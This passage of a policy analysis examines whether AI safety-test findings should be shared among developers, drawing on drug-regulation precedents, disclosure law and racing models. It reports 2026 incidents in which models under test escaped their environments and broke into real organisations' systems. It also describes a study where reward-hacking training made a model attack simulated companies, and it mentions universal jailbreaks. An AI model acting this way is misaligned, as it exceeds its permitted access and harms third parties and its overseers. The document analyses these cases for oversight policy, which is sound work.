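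These cases show that a developer can act quickly on a government finding, but not how often developers do, since companies are more likely to write about the findings they fixed. Conditions in these cases also favoured action. The testers and engineers met about once a week, the engineers could get help with specific issues, and OpenAI could make the repairs without giving up a product. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR about a similar cycle of testing, fixing and retesting.

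B would rarely have these conditions when the finding was about A's model. It might get a short description weeks later, with nobody to ask about it. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to generalize results much beyond the settings in which testers obtained them. B's managers could reasonably raise the same objection if somebody asked them to delay a release because of A's result.

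Developers building similar agents could still learn from OpenAI's account of its work with CAISI that an attacker could combine ordinary software flaws with a hijacked agent, and that flaws that look harmless alone might not be. OpenAI published the account in September 2025, about two months after the work took place. Developers who read it could then start checking their own agents, but any who had released an agent in August were already exposed.

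### How much learning is still lost

If B tests its models well and is six months from a release, it probably loses little from confidentiality. Before the release, it may learn from its own tests, A's card or AISI's published work that models of this generation can take over a network. The main harm is that B learns this later, which matters most if the fix takes months.

The loss is much greater if B is about to release. Cards, published fixes and new hires usually come too late, and B will have an evaluator who knows about the problem only by luck. B must then rely on its own tests, which A's result might have shown to be flawed. In the invented case, B's test stopped too early, so running it again would have repeated the mistake.

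Lessons about testing spread most, since evaluators can reuse them without naming the model they came from. Details of safeguard failures, such as the attack on GPT-5.5, spread least. Premise 3 therefore holds for many safeguard findings and for early warnings of new abilities, but much less for general lessons that B has time to learn.

The evidence for premise 4 is thinner. Developers fix specific flaws in their own products, so B would probably run a quick check if it heard about a similar flaw in A's. But none of the studies, frameworks or company accounts discussed here describes a developer that delayed a release because of a finding about a rival's model, and some frameworks could even make a delay less likely. The learning that confidentiality prevents is therefore probably mostly checks and repairs that B could have made within days. Findings that would have stopped a release are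 probably much rarer, but a single one could matter more than all the other findings together.

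## Cases in which findings reached other firms late or not at all

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The disclosures came one at a time, which makes it possible to trace who learned what from whom. The companies and a contractor ran these tests, not governments. But the developers had to decide whether to tell other companies that might have the same problem, and that question also arises with government findings.

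### The 2026 breaches

OpenAI was the first to announce a breach, on 21 July. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) said that the company's models had got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described incidents in tests built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that checks models' hacking abilities for several leading developers.

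On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that its models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Meta announced a similar incident the next day. Google confirmed three on 18 September, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

One OpenAI incident happened before the Hugging Face attack but became public later. On 11 September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced an attack on RubyGems, a software distribution service, to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident but described the agents' tasks as benign.

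Some of the dates are more certain than others. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August technical report. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates all the incidents in Irregular's tests to May, but Anthropic says its earliest ones happened in April. Anthropic's date is more reliable because the company had searched its own records. OpenAI gave no date for its incident in Irregular's tests, and press reports of Meta's statement give none either.

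| Developer | Who ran the test | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (RubyGems) | OpenAI | 11 May | Unknown | 11 September |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | 11–13 July | By 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Probably May | 29 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic | Irregular | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Irregular | Probably May | Late July | 5 August |
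| Google | Irregular | May | Late July | 18 September |

Most of the delay in the Irregular cases came from late discovery, not confidentiality. The test machines had internet access they were not supposed to have. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew this until late July, so for about three months there was no finding to share.

The incidents were easy to miss because they were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found six that led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Had it checked a random tenth of those runs, it would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six. Anthropic later said it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A company that works this way needs a reason to search all of them before it can expect to find such incidents.

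### How OpenAI's disclosure reached its rivals

Anthropic says it began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one of its customers, which supports this sequence. Its spokesperson told Sabin that all the relevant developers had been told by the end of July.

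OpenAI therefore learned of another incident involving its own models eight days after its first announcement, through a rival and a contractor. Meta and Google probably learned of theirs the same way. The incidents might have been discovered anyway, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack on 16 July and Irregular could have checked its logs unprompted. But the fault had gone unnoticed since April, and Anthropic has twice credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting its search, which it would have little reason to do for a rival if it weren't true.

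Only Anthropic has reported searching its records because of what another developer disclosed. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' activity because of its own incident. Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews, but it isn't clear how many did.

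In its search, Anthropic found a different fault from the one OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI's models had escaped from a supposedly sealed environment, while Anthropic's had a connection that somebody had left open. If Anthropic had checked its test environment only for OpenAI's flaw, it might have found nothing and stopped there. So a finding can be useful to other developers even when its immediate cause is specific to one company, because they learn what kind of failure to look for. This makes premise 2 somewhat easier to satisfy than the earlier analysis of shared causes suggests, at least for companies that keep good records and have the staff to search them.

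The details OpenAI published were also useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack and partly on the incidents at AISI. Anthropic first trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In the simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

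The result suggests that rewarding cheating in training makes this kind of behaviour worse, which is relevant to every developer that trains models similarly. The result is less reassuring about Anthropic's public models, because some of the company's models had attacked real systems that spring and summer. Anthropic could build these tests only because OpenAI and AISI had described what happened in some detail.

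Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, moved its riskiest internal tests to better isolated systems, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It says that OpenAI's disclosure showed the need to strengthen the test environment itself, but most of these steps were a response to its own incidents. The case therefore gives premise 4 limited support. News about a rival led a developer to make a large, fast check, and its findings led to costly changes. There is no report that the news alone delayed a release.

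### A warning that AISI might have used

Government testers can also need to hear about a developer's findings. On 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents, AISI began the hacking test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations. By then Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests and knew that Mythos 5 had attacked a real target in one of Irregular's tests. In its account, Anthropic says it told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but it does not mention telling AISI.

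If Anthropic had messaged AISI on 24 July, AISI might have postponed the test or tightened its instructions. According to OpenAI, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but had not told the models how they could use it, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. But AISI went ahead with the test when it could already read OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, so another warning might not have changed much.

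AISI then shared its own finding quickly. Its security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. It published a report the next day, so other developers could learn of the activity about a day after OpenAI did.

### What Irregular told its clients

An evaluator with several clients can notice a fault that affects all of them, which no single client can do. Irregular seems to have passed on the warning within days. OpenAI's post says that Irregular also "communicated about related incidents involving other labs from the same testing environment", but not to whom or in how much detail. Irregular's contracts are not public, so it is unknown whether it needed anyone's permission or could name one client to another.

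Irregular said much less in public than in private. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes a spokesperson describing Meta's incident as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had been affected. By its own later account, Irregular had told Google more than a week earlier.

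Irregular published its findings later in August. It said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, although Google had not yet done so. Elsewhere in the post it referred only to "some of the relevant parties". An outside developer who read the first phrase would reasonably have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved.

The post does contain information other evaluators can use. Irregular traced the main incident to a single test scenario in which the name of an invented company happened to match a real website. Breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also said that most frontier models could easily have broken into the website, so the incident revealed little about any particular model.

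But the post gives no dates or total count for the breaches. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the post offers three explanations for the matching name: staff made a mistake, the website was too obscure for an ordinary check to find, or the website appeared after staff had designed the test. Irregular proposes to check names again before each test, which Woodward notes directly addresses only the third explanation. Another evaluator would therefore not know whether to adopt the same fix or make its first check more thorough.

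Irregular asks for clearer ways to share information across organisations, including rules for sharing transcripts that are agreed before anything goes wrong. It also promised a paper on best practices. In the meantime, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a list of practices. These include cutting off internet access by default, checking the setup before every test, telling the model explicitly what is out of bounds, and watching runs as they happen. If an evaluator adopts these practices for all its work, its other clients will benefit without seeing Anthropic's results.

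### What Google's silence cost

Google waited about seven weeks after hearing from Irregular to confirm the incidents. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, it initially decided not to disclose them because they had caused no damage, and confirmed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google says it informed the three affected businesses and federal authorities.

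The delay probably did other developers little harm. Irregular's other affected clients had already heard about the fault, and everyone else could read about it in Anthropic's post. Google could not have warned them of the fault itself much earlier.

Google could have told other developers how its model behaved. Anthropic reported that one of its models carried on after realising that its target was real, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped. Google says that its model stopped in all three of its incidents. With Google's account, a developer trying to predict its own model's behaviour would have had twice as many described incidents to go on. But nobody outside Google seems to have checked the account, and Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved, so the information is still of limited use.

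Google's disclosure also changed how the other three could be interpreted. Constantin argues that losses of control at four companies suggest a problem with what models can do if they happened separately, but a problem with a supplier if they came from one faulty test environment. The four companies' incidents in Irregular's tests are close to a single observation for estimating how often test environments fail. They provide some evidence about how different models behave once an environment has failed, though the models faced much the same scenario.

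The delay in the RubyGems case may have mattered more, because that incident happened ten weeks before OpenAI's first announcement. If OpenAI knew about it in May and had disclosed it then, Anthropic might have searched its records that month and found the open connection before the Hugging Face attack and the incidents at AISI, although the connection had nothing to do with either. But it isn't known when OpenAI found out, and the company might have thought the incident too minor to report.

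OpenAI has since promised to publish cases of misaligned behaviour faster, even before it has fully fixed them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes the company's reasoning that such cases may help identify problems other developers will face as their systems reach similar capabilities. This is close to the argument for sharing findings among all developers, and OpenAI makes it even though it would bear much of the embarrassment. The first batch, published in September, contained six cases. OpenAI had discovered at least three of them on 25 May, nearly four months before other developers heard about them.

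### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models without publicly explaining what it had found. According to a letter from five U.S. senators dated 3 August 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

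The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all restrictions on 30 June. It had originally cited an undisclosed national security concern. The senators write that this was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding", presumably a way around the safeguards that worked only for a limited range of requests. They do not say who found it, so it may not have come from a government test.

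Anthropic must have learned something about the problem during the negotiations, but how much it knew on 12 June isn't public. Other developers could see that the government considered something about these models serious enough to restrict them immediately. They could have learned little about their own models from this, since AISI had already found broader jailbreaks in every system it tested. They would have needed to know at least the type of request and the type of safeguard that had failed.

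It is unclear from the available accounts whether the government tried the same jailbreak on other companies' models. It could have done so without special access, since rival models were on the market, and the first attempts would probably have taken hours. The result would also have mattered for the government's decision to restrict only Anthropic, which left much of the danger in place if the jailbreak worked on a comparable model from another developer. If it worked on no other model, other developers lost little by not hearing about it.

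OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. The government may have been concerned about the same weakness or about something unrelated, such as the model's hacking abilities. The senators mention the two cases together but do not claim they had the same cause.

The senators complained mainly about unpredictability. They feared that customers who could lose access to American models overnight would turn to Chinese ones, and they wanted Congress kept informed. They also asked how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from fixable vulnerabilities and from unacceptable capabilities, while treating developers with comparable capabilities consistently. This question bears directly on other developers, because an agency can hardly do this without testing several developers' models for the same weakness. CyberScoop's *Dem senators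 criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026) reported that none of the officials' departments and offices had immediately responded.

### Rivals' failed drug trials

The evidence on how companies react to bad news about their rivals is better in drug development, where researchers have measured it. In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Joshua Krieger of Harvard Business School studied what drug companies do with their own projects after a competitor abandons a similar one.

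News that a competitor has given up on a project gives a company a reason to continue its own, because it has one fewer competitor. It is also a reason to stop, because the competitor may have given up because the underlying scientific idea doesn't work. Krieger used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how decisions changed in projects affected by such news with how they changed over the same period in unaffected projects. This helps separate the effect of the news from general trends, such as a year in which many companies cut their research budgets.

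He found that the second effect was stronger. Companies reacted most when the failed project was in the same market and used the same technology as their own, becoming more than twice as likely to end their project. This fits the updating formula, in which a rival's bad result matters more when the two products share more of their risk.

The study shows that companies can take a competitor's failure seriously enough to give up on a product, which nobody has yet shown for AI developers. But most projects can still continue when the rate of ending them doubles. If companies would normally end 5% of such projects in a given period and the news raises this to 10%, nine in ten continue. The study also doesn't prove that the companies were right to stop, since some of the projects they ended might have succeeded.

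### Confidential rejection letters

The companies Krieger studied could react only to failures they heard about. For many years, they heard little about why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had turned down a competitor's drug. When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems. The FDA used to keep these letters confidential, so outsiders depended on what the company chose to announce.

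Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA used their access to the letters to check those announcements in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ. The study covered 61 applications for new drugs that the agency had initially declined to approve between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers divided each letter into separate statements and looked for matching ones in the company's press release.

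The companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 the release matched none of the letter's statements. So in 24 cases (39%), the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company's press release. The press releases contained 93 of the letters' 687 statements (about 14%).

Press releases often left out important problems too. Of 32 letters that asked for a new clinical trial on safety or effectiveness, 13 had no matching statement in the press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had received the drug, and only one press release mentioned this. Companies with similar drugs would have wanted to know about the higher death rates in the other six cases.

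The study gives reason not to rely on system cards as a substitute for government reports. A developer describing a government's findings in its own card has some of the same reasons to leave things out as a company writing a press release. The amount left out may be quite different, though, because a card is a long technical document, while a press release is usually short and partly meant for investors. An institute could measure this in the same way, by comparing its confidential reports with developers' cards and publishing only the totals.

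The FDA has since begun to publish the letters themselves. In July 2025 it released more than 200, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. These concerned products that it later approved, so competitors could often already see that the company had overcome the problems. In September 2025 it added 89 more, including letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and said it would publish new ones promptly. The second step is potentially more useful to competitors because it covers products that may never reach the market, and because competitors can read the FDA's reasons while still developing their own products. In AI testing, the equivalent would be a report on a model that its developer has shelved.

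### Differences between drugs and AI models

A drug company that abandons a hopeless project saves the cost of further trials, so acting on a competitor's failure often raises its profits. An AI developer that delays a release usually loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Krieger's result is therefore a better guide to whether developers would drop an unpromising line of research than to whether they would hold back a finished model that would sell well despite its risks. The financial incentive to repair a model is mixed, because repairs cost money but can prevent an expensive accident.

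Drug companies can also judge more easily than AI developers whether a competitor's failure is relevant to them, because they often know which disease the other drug was meant to treat and how it was supposed to work. AI developers say little about how they train their models, so a company that hears about a dangerous ability in a rival's model may not be able to tell whether the same cause is present in its own.

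AI developers may also need findings sooner than drug companies do. Drugs take years to develop, so a letter published months late can still prevent a competitor from starting a doomed trial. A developer about to release a model may need the information within days. The warning about Irregular's test environment did spread that quickly, but the FDA's first batch of letters, some of them several years old, would have been useless on that timescale.

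A company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it has to keep submitting applications even if it doesn't want its rejection letters published. But the British and American institutes depend on access that developers can withdraw, so publishing in the same way could leave them with fewer findings to publish.

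## Reasons for keeping results confidential, and the replies

Premise 5 is that sharing a finding does more good than harm. Possible harms include losing access to models, exposing trade secrets, helping attackers, revealing secret intelligence, breaking competition law and making developers race harder. How serious each harm is depends on the kind of finding and on who hears it. A public report reaches attackers and investors, while a confidential briefing may reach only a few dozen engineers.

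### Trade secrets and release plans

Suppose testers told developer B that developer A had an unreleased model that could take over a network. Besides the risk, B would learn that the model existed, that A was far enough along to have it tested, and that it could carry out long tasks with software tools, an ability A probably hopes to sell. B could then bring its own launch forward, cut its prices or move researchers onto the same problem.

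A also has to trust everyone who handles the result. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, report that AI companies worry about losing intellectual property, trade secrets or their reputation because of poor security elsewhere. American officials also have reason to be cautious, because it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

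These are good reasons to protect capability findings and some safeguard findings, such as those that describe how A's filters work. Testers could wait to share findings until A releases its model, when much of the sensitivity disappears, but in the invented case B releases its model weeks before A does, so the warning would have lost most of its value by then.

Testers can partly avoid this by sharing the warning without identifying the product. They could tell B that long test runs have revealed network attacks that short runs missed. B might guess whose model it was, but it would not learn A's launch plans or how A trained the model. Findings about testing contain few trade secrets. Findings about unwanted behaviour are more often embarrassing than commercially valuable, and OpenAI has promised to publish some of its own.

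### Help for attackers

Anyone who can copy and paste can use a published universal jailbreak. If the weakness transfers between models, one leaked report could expose several companies' products. Even if a report leaves out the attack, attackers learn from it that one exists and roughly where to look. This reason for confidentiality applies mainly to findings about safeguards.

Security researchers have long had the same problem with flaws in ordinary software. If they published a flaw immediately, attackers could use it before the vendor had a fix, but the vendor might do nothing for years if nobody else was told. The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish after a fixed period, whether or not a fix exists. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90, or seven if attackers are already using the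 flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero generally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it began to announce, about a week after each report and without technical details, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. It did this partly because companies that build on other companies' code often hear about flaws late.

Rivals can also work on a shared flaw in secret. In mid-2017, researchers told the leading chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let a program read data it should not have access to. The chipmakers and the largest software and cloud companies, many of them direct competitors, spent about seven months preparing fixes. The news leaked in January 2018, a few days before the planned announcement. Some smaller cloud companies did not know about the flaws until then.

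O'Brien and colleagues propose something similar for dangerous AI capabilities. A government coordinator would collect reports and pass them to "defenders", which include other AI companies as well as agencies, before the public heard about them. In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model is much better at attacking critical infrastructure. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so a comparable model built by an adversary a year later can do little harm. As of June 2024, they found no deadlines for reporting such capabilities. They point to rules for cyber incidents as a precedent, including one that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report.

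A fixed delay suits some AI findings better than others. A developer can often change a filter within days, but a weakness that comes from training may outlast a 90-day deadline, and nobody can repair open weights that people have already downloaded. A dangerous capability may have no fix inside the model. In the infrastructure scenario, for example, most of the repairs were to other people's systems.

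Every additional recipient could leak the results. If each of five developers had a 2% chance of leaking an attack before all of them had fixed the weakness, the total chance of a leak would be about 10%. But keeping quiet is also risky, because attackers may find the weakness themselves. AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. And once A has fixed its model and described the problem in its system card, attackers can try the same approach on B's model. The danger from attackers is therefore a strong argument against publishing a transferable safeguard weakness, but it is often an argument for warning B privately. B hardly needs the details of a weakness that is specific to A's model.

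Publishing findings about testing carries a smaller, different risk. If the test tasks circulate, a developer could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little. Publishing the lesson that tests should run for longer does not create this risk.

### The threat of losing access

An institute that loses access to a model has nothing to share about it, and even the tested developer no longer benefits from the test. A company could cause this without leaving the programme, by handing over the model a week later, leaving its filters switched on, or withholding the helpful-only version. The risk of losing access could be a reason to keep any kind of finding confidential, though it applies least to lessons about testing, which reveal little about the company.

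The amount of lost access that sharing can justify depends on how much other developers gain. If a confidential test is worth 1 to the tested developer, and sharing the result adds a total value of s for all the other developers, sharing is worthwhile overall as long as the proportion of tests lost stays below s / (1 + s). If the others together gain a fifth as much as the tested developer, that limit is one test in six. If they gain just as much, it is half. This assumes that the lost tests are typical, but the developers with the worst results might be the first to withdraw.

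Some evidence suggests that companies care about controlling what testers say. OpenAI required outside evaluators of GPT-5 to get its approval before publishing. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the largest companies can limit independent evaluation firms' access or stop using them.

But the public record doesn't show developers leaving because an institute shared results. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their American agreements after the joint reports of 2024 named their models, and AISI still got early access to GPT-6 Astra after giving its account of the July 2026 incidents. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but it did so after the American government asked to test it first.

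This evidence is weaker than it looks, because institutes may have published only what the companies could accept, and a company could have reduced its cooperation without outsiders noticing. Institutes could partly settle the question by publishing each year how often developers granted each type of access that testers asked for.

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. American regulators can buy a car from a dealer, so a manufacturer cannot stop the test by refusing to cooperate. Testers can do much the same with AI products already on the market, as the Government Accountability Office did. A developer's threat to withdraw cooperation matters when testers need access to unreleased models or to models with the safeguards switched off.

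### Secret intelligence

Sometimes a result is worrying only because of something an intelligence agency knows. The agency may have learned, for example, that a foreign hacking group is held back by the lack of one skill, which A's model supplies. If testers explained to B why the result mattered, they would reveal what the agency knew about the group and perhaps how it had found out. Under the White House's order of June 2026, the benchmarks for hacking abilities are also classified, so the same problem can affect findings about testing.

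The law can also discourage developers from testing their models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model might work out classified information by itself, and that mishandling nuclear secrets can bring criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, although it is unclear how these laws apply to AI output. B might therefore hesitate to test whether its own model has the same ability.

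Staff with security clearances at other developers could receive some of these findings. The United States gives clearances to employees of private companies that do secret work for it, and developers with defence contracts probably have a few cleared employees. An agency would still have to decide that they needed the information, and their employer would need an approved place to discuss and store it. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who normally cannot get an American clearance, and a developer based abroad might have no cleared staff.

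The cleared employee would then have to ask colleagues to change a test or delay a release without saying why. Managers might agree to an inexpensive check, but they would be less willing to hold back a product for reasons none of them could examine.

Intelligence agencies get around this by writing reports with a "tearline" when they warn people outside their own circle. The version below the tearline omits sources and methods, so people with a lower clearance or none can read it. Such a version could be very useful to B. For instance, an instruction to allow 50 million tokens for each hacking task reveals nothing about a foreign group.

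Separating what can be published from what must stay secret takes effort, and officials may find it easier to classify everything. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Associated Press, said the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of concerns such as privacy and consumer protection. In the letter from his office, Senator Budd welcomed the National Security Agency's expertise and warned that adversaries could steal American technology, but he still wanted CAISI to publish where possible. Secrecy is easiest to justify for findings about models' hacking and weapons capabilities. AISI's account of model misbehaviour shows that detailed findings about unwanted behaviour can be published within days.

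### Competition law

American and European competition law both restrict what rivals may tell each other. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effect, and they are more suspicious when a few companies dominate the market and the information is current, secret and specific to one company. These conditions all apply to test results on unreleased frontier models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes similar restrictions. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an exchange can break the law if it makes rivals' future conduct easier to predict, and a disclosure by one company can be enough.

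In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues named uncertainty about antitrust law and fear of leaks as the two main obstacles to companies sharing evaluation results. That December, the US competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official advice about what the law allows.

Antitrust guidance on cybersecurity is more favorable to sharing. In 2014 the same authorities said that competition law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, which is usually technical and very different from information about prices or business plans. A 2015 law exempted certain exchanges from antitrust liability, including exchanges about methods of defeating a security control. The exemption would probably cover a method of hijacking a rival's AI agent, but it might not cover a jailbreak that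 extracts advice on biological weapons, because the law is about protecting information systems. Congress let the law lapse in September 2025 and then revived it for a few months, so developers could hardly rely on it for a permanent arrangement.

Developers' response to a finding may create more legal risk than the finding itself. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept the harms of competition as a defence. Developers that agreed to delay their releases because of an alarming test result could face a similar objection. This risk limits how far they can solve the unilateralist's curse. In the example with five developers, pooling worked so well only because all of them acted on the average estimate.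 Receiving the same finding and deciding separately is legally safer for companies, but it is a weaker remedy.

A government can also reduce the legal risk by passing on the information itself. If AISI tells developer B about a flaw in developer A's safeguards, A and B have not made an agreement, unless they are using AISI as a go-between to reach one. Developers that want to exchange results directly can ask the US Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. The legal risk is greatest for capability findings that reveal future products and release dates. A description of a jailbreak or a faulty test environment has little bearing on prices or output.

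### Racing

A developer that hears how capable a rival's model is may take fewer safety precautions to keep up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this could happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins.

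The probability that the winning team's AI works equals the team's level of precautions. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams if a rival's AI works, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the danger develops in four steps:

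1. B learns that A is slightly ahead, and that it could overtake A by dropping a few precautions.
2. A knows this too, and drops some of its own precautions to stay in front.
3. They continue until B would have to take so much risk to win that it would rather let A win.
4. A's level of precautions then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, A's precautions are at 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80%.

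A large lead has the opposite effect, because B gives up and A can afford to be careful. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones are more careful. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which means that every team must be weak. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
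|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing about rivals makes things worse in the first two rows and better in the third, where the teams are less hostile and differ less in capability. The column of zeros is a problem for anyone who uses the model to argue for confidential testing. Taken literally, it implies that testers should not even tell A about A's own AI model, because every team in the theoretical model already knows exactly how much risk its precautions leave and so cannot benefit from learning about a danger.

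The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In the case they plot, the threshold is about where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, the reduction in risk from discovering a large gap outweighs the increase from discovering a small one.

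They also give an example of secrecy feeding a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four, it had built 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

Several AI companies earn large revenues without having the best model, which suggests that small leads are not decisive today. But a developer might think they are if it believed that the first company to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently. Experimental results are also concerning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when their own risk was highest, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead.

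All of this is about news of a rival's progress. News of a hazard can have a different effect, as two small changes to the model of Armstrong and colleagues show. In the first, everyone learns that an AI is only half as likely to work as they had thought, whatever precautions its builders take. Every possible payoff falls by half, so no team has a reason to change its behaviour.

Now suppose the news is that precautions matter more than everyone had thought, so that the probability of success is the square of the level of precautions. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 0.5 and no knowledge of anyone's capability. Before the news, each chooses precautions of 0.25. If they never heard the news, the chance of a disaster would be about 94%. Once they hear it, each doubles its precautions to 0.5, and the chance falls to 75%. So, at least in this model, a finding only that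 AI is more dangerous has no effect, while a finding about how much precautions matter makes a race safer.

General bad news can also help in a model where developers can respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. With the figures from one of the paper's examples, mutual restraint cannot last if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or hold back. Above 1, a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

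A finding that raised both firms' estimates from 0.4 to 0.9 would therefore make restraint possible but not certain. This inference goes beyond the paper, in which the firms already know the hazard. A reassuring finding could instead start a race.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because one firm can build a lead before the other notices. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could help by revealing progress earlier. But they show in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that transparency has mixed effects. If firms only partly trust each other to stop, faster news can tempt each to wait until it sees the other stop first.

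*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about making models more capable. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Government testers could not cause this slowdown by sharing test results, because the results don't show how to build the models.

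Capability findings are difficult to handle because they usually reveal both a danger and who is ahead. If developer B hears that developer A's model can take over a network, B learns of the danger and that it may be behind, and it could respond to either. B learns much less about who is ahead from a jailbreak, a case of unwanted behaviour or a flaw in a common test. It can also often take a precaution in response, such as retraining a filter or closing an internet connection, so the racing argument gives little reason to withhold these findings.

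### The cost of sharing each kind of finding

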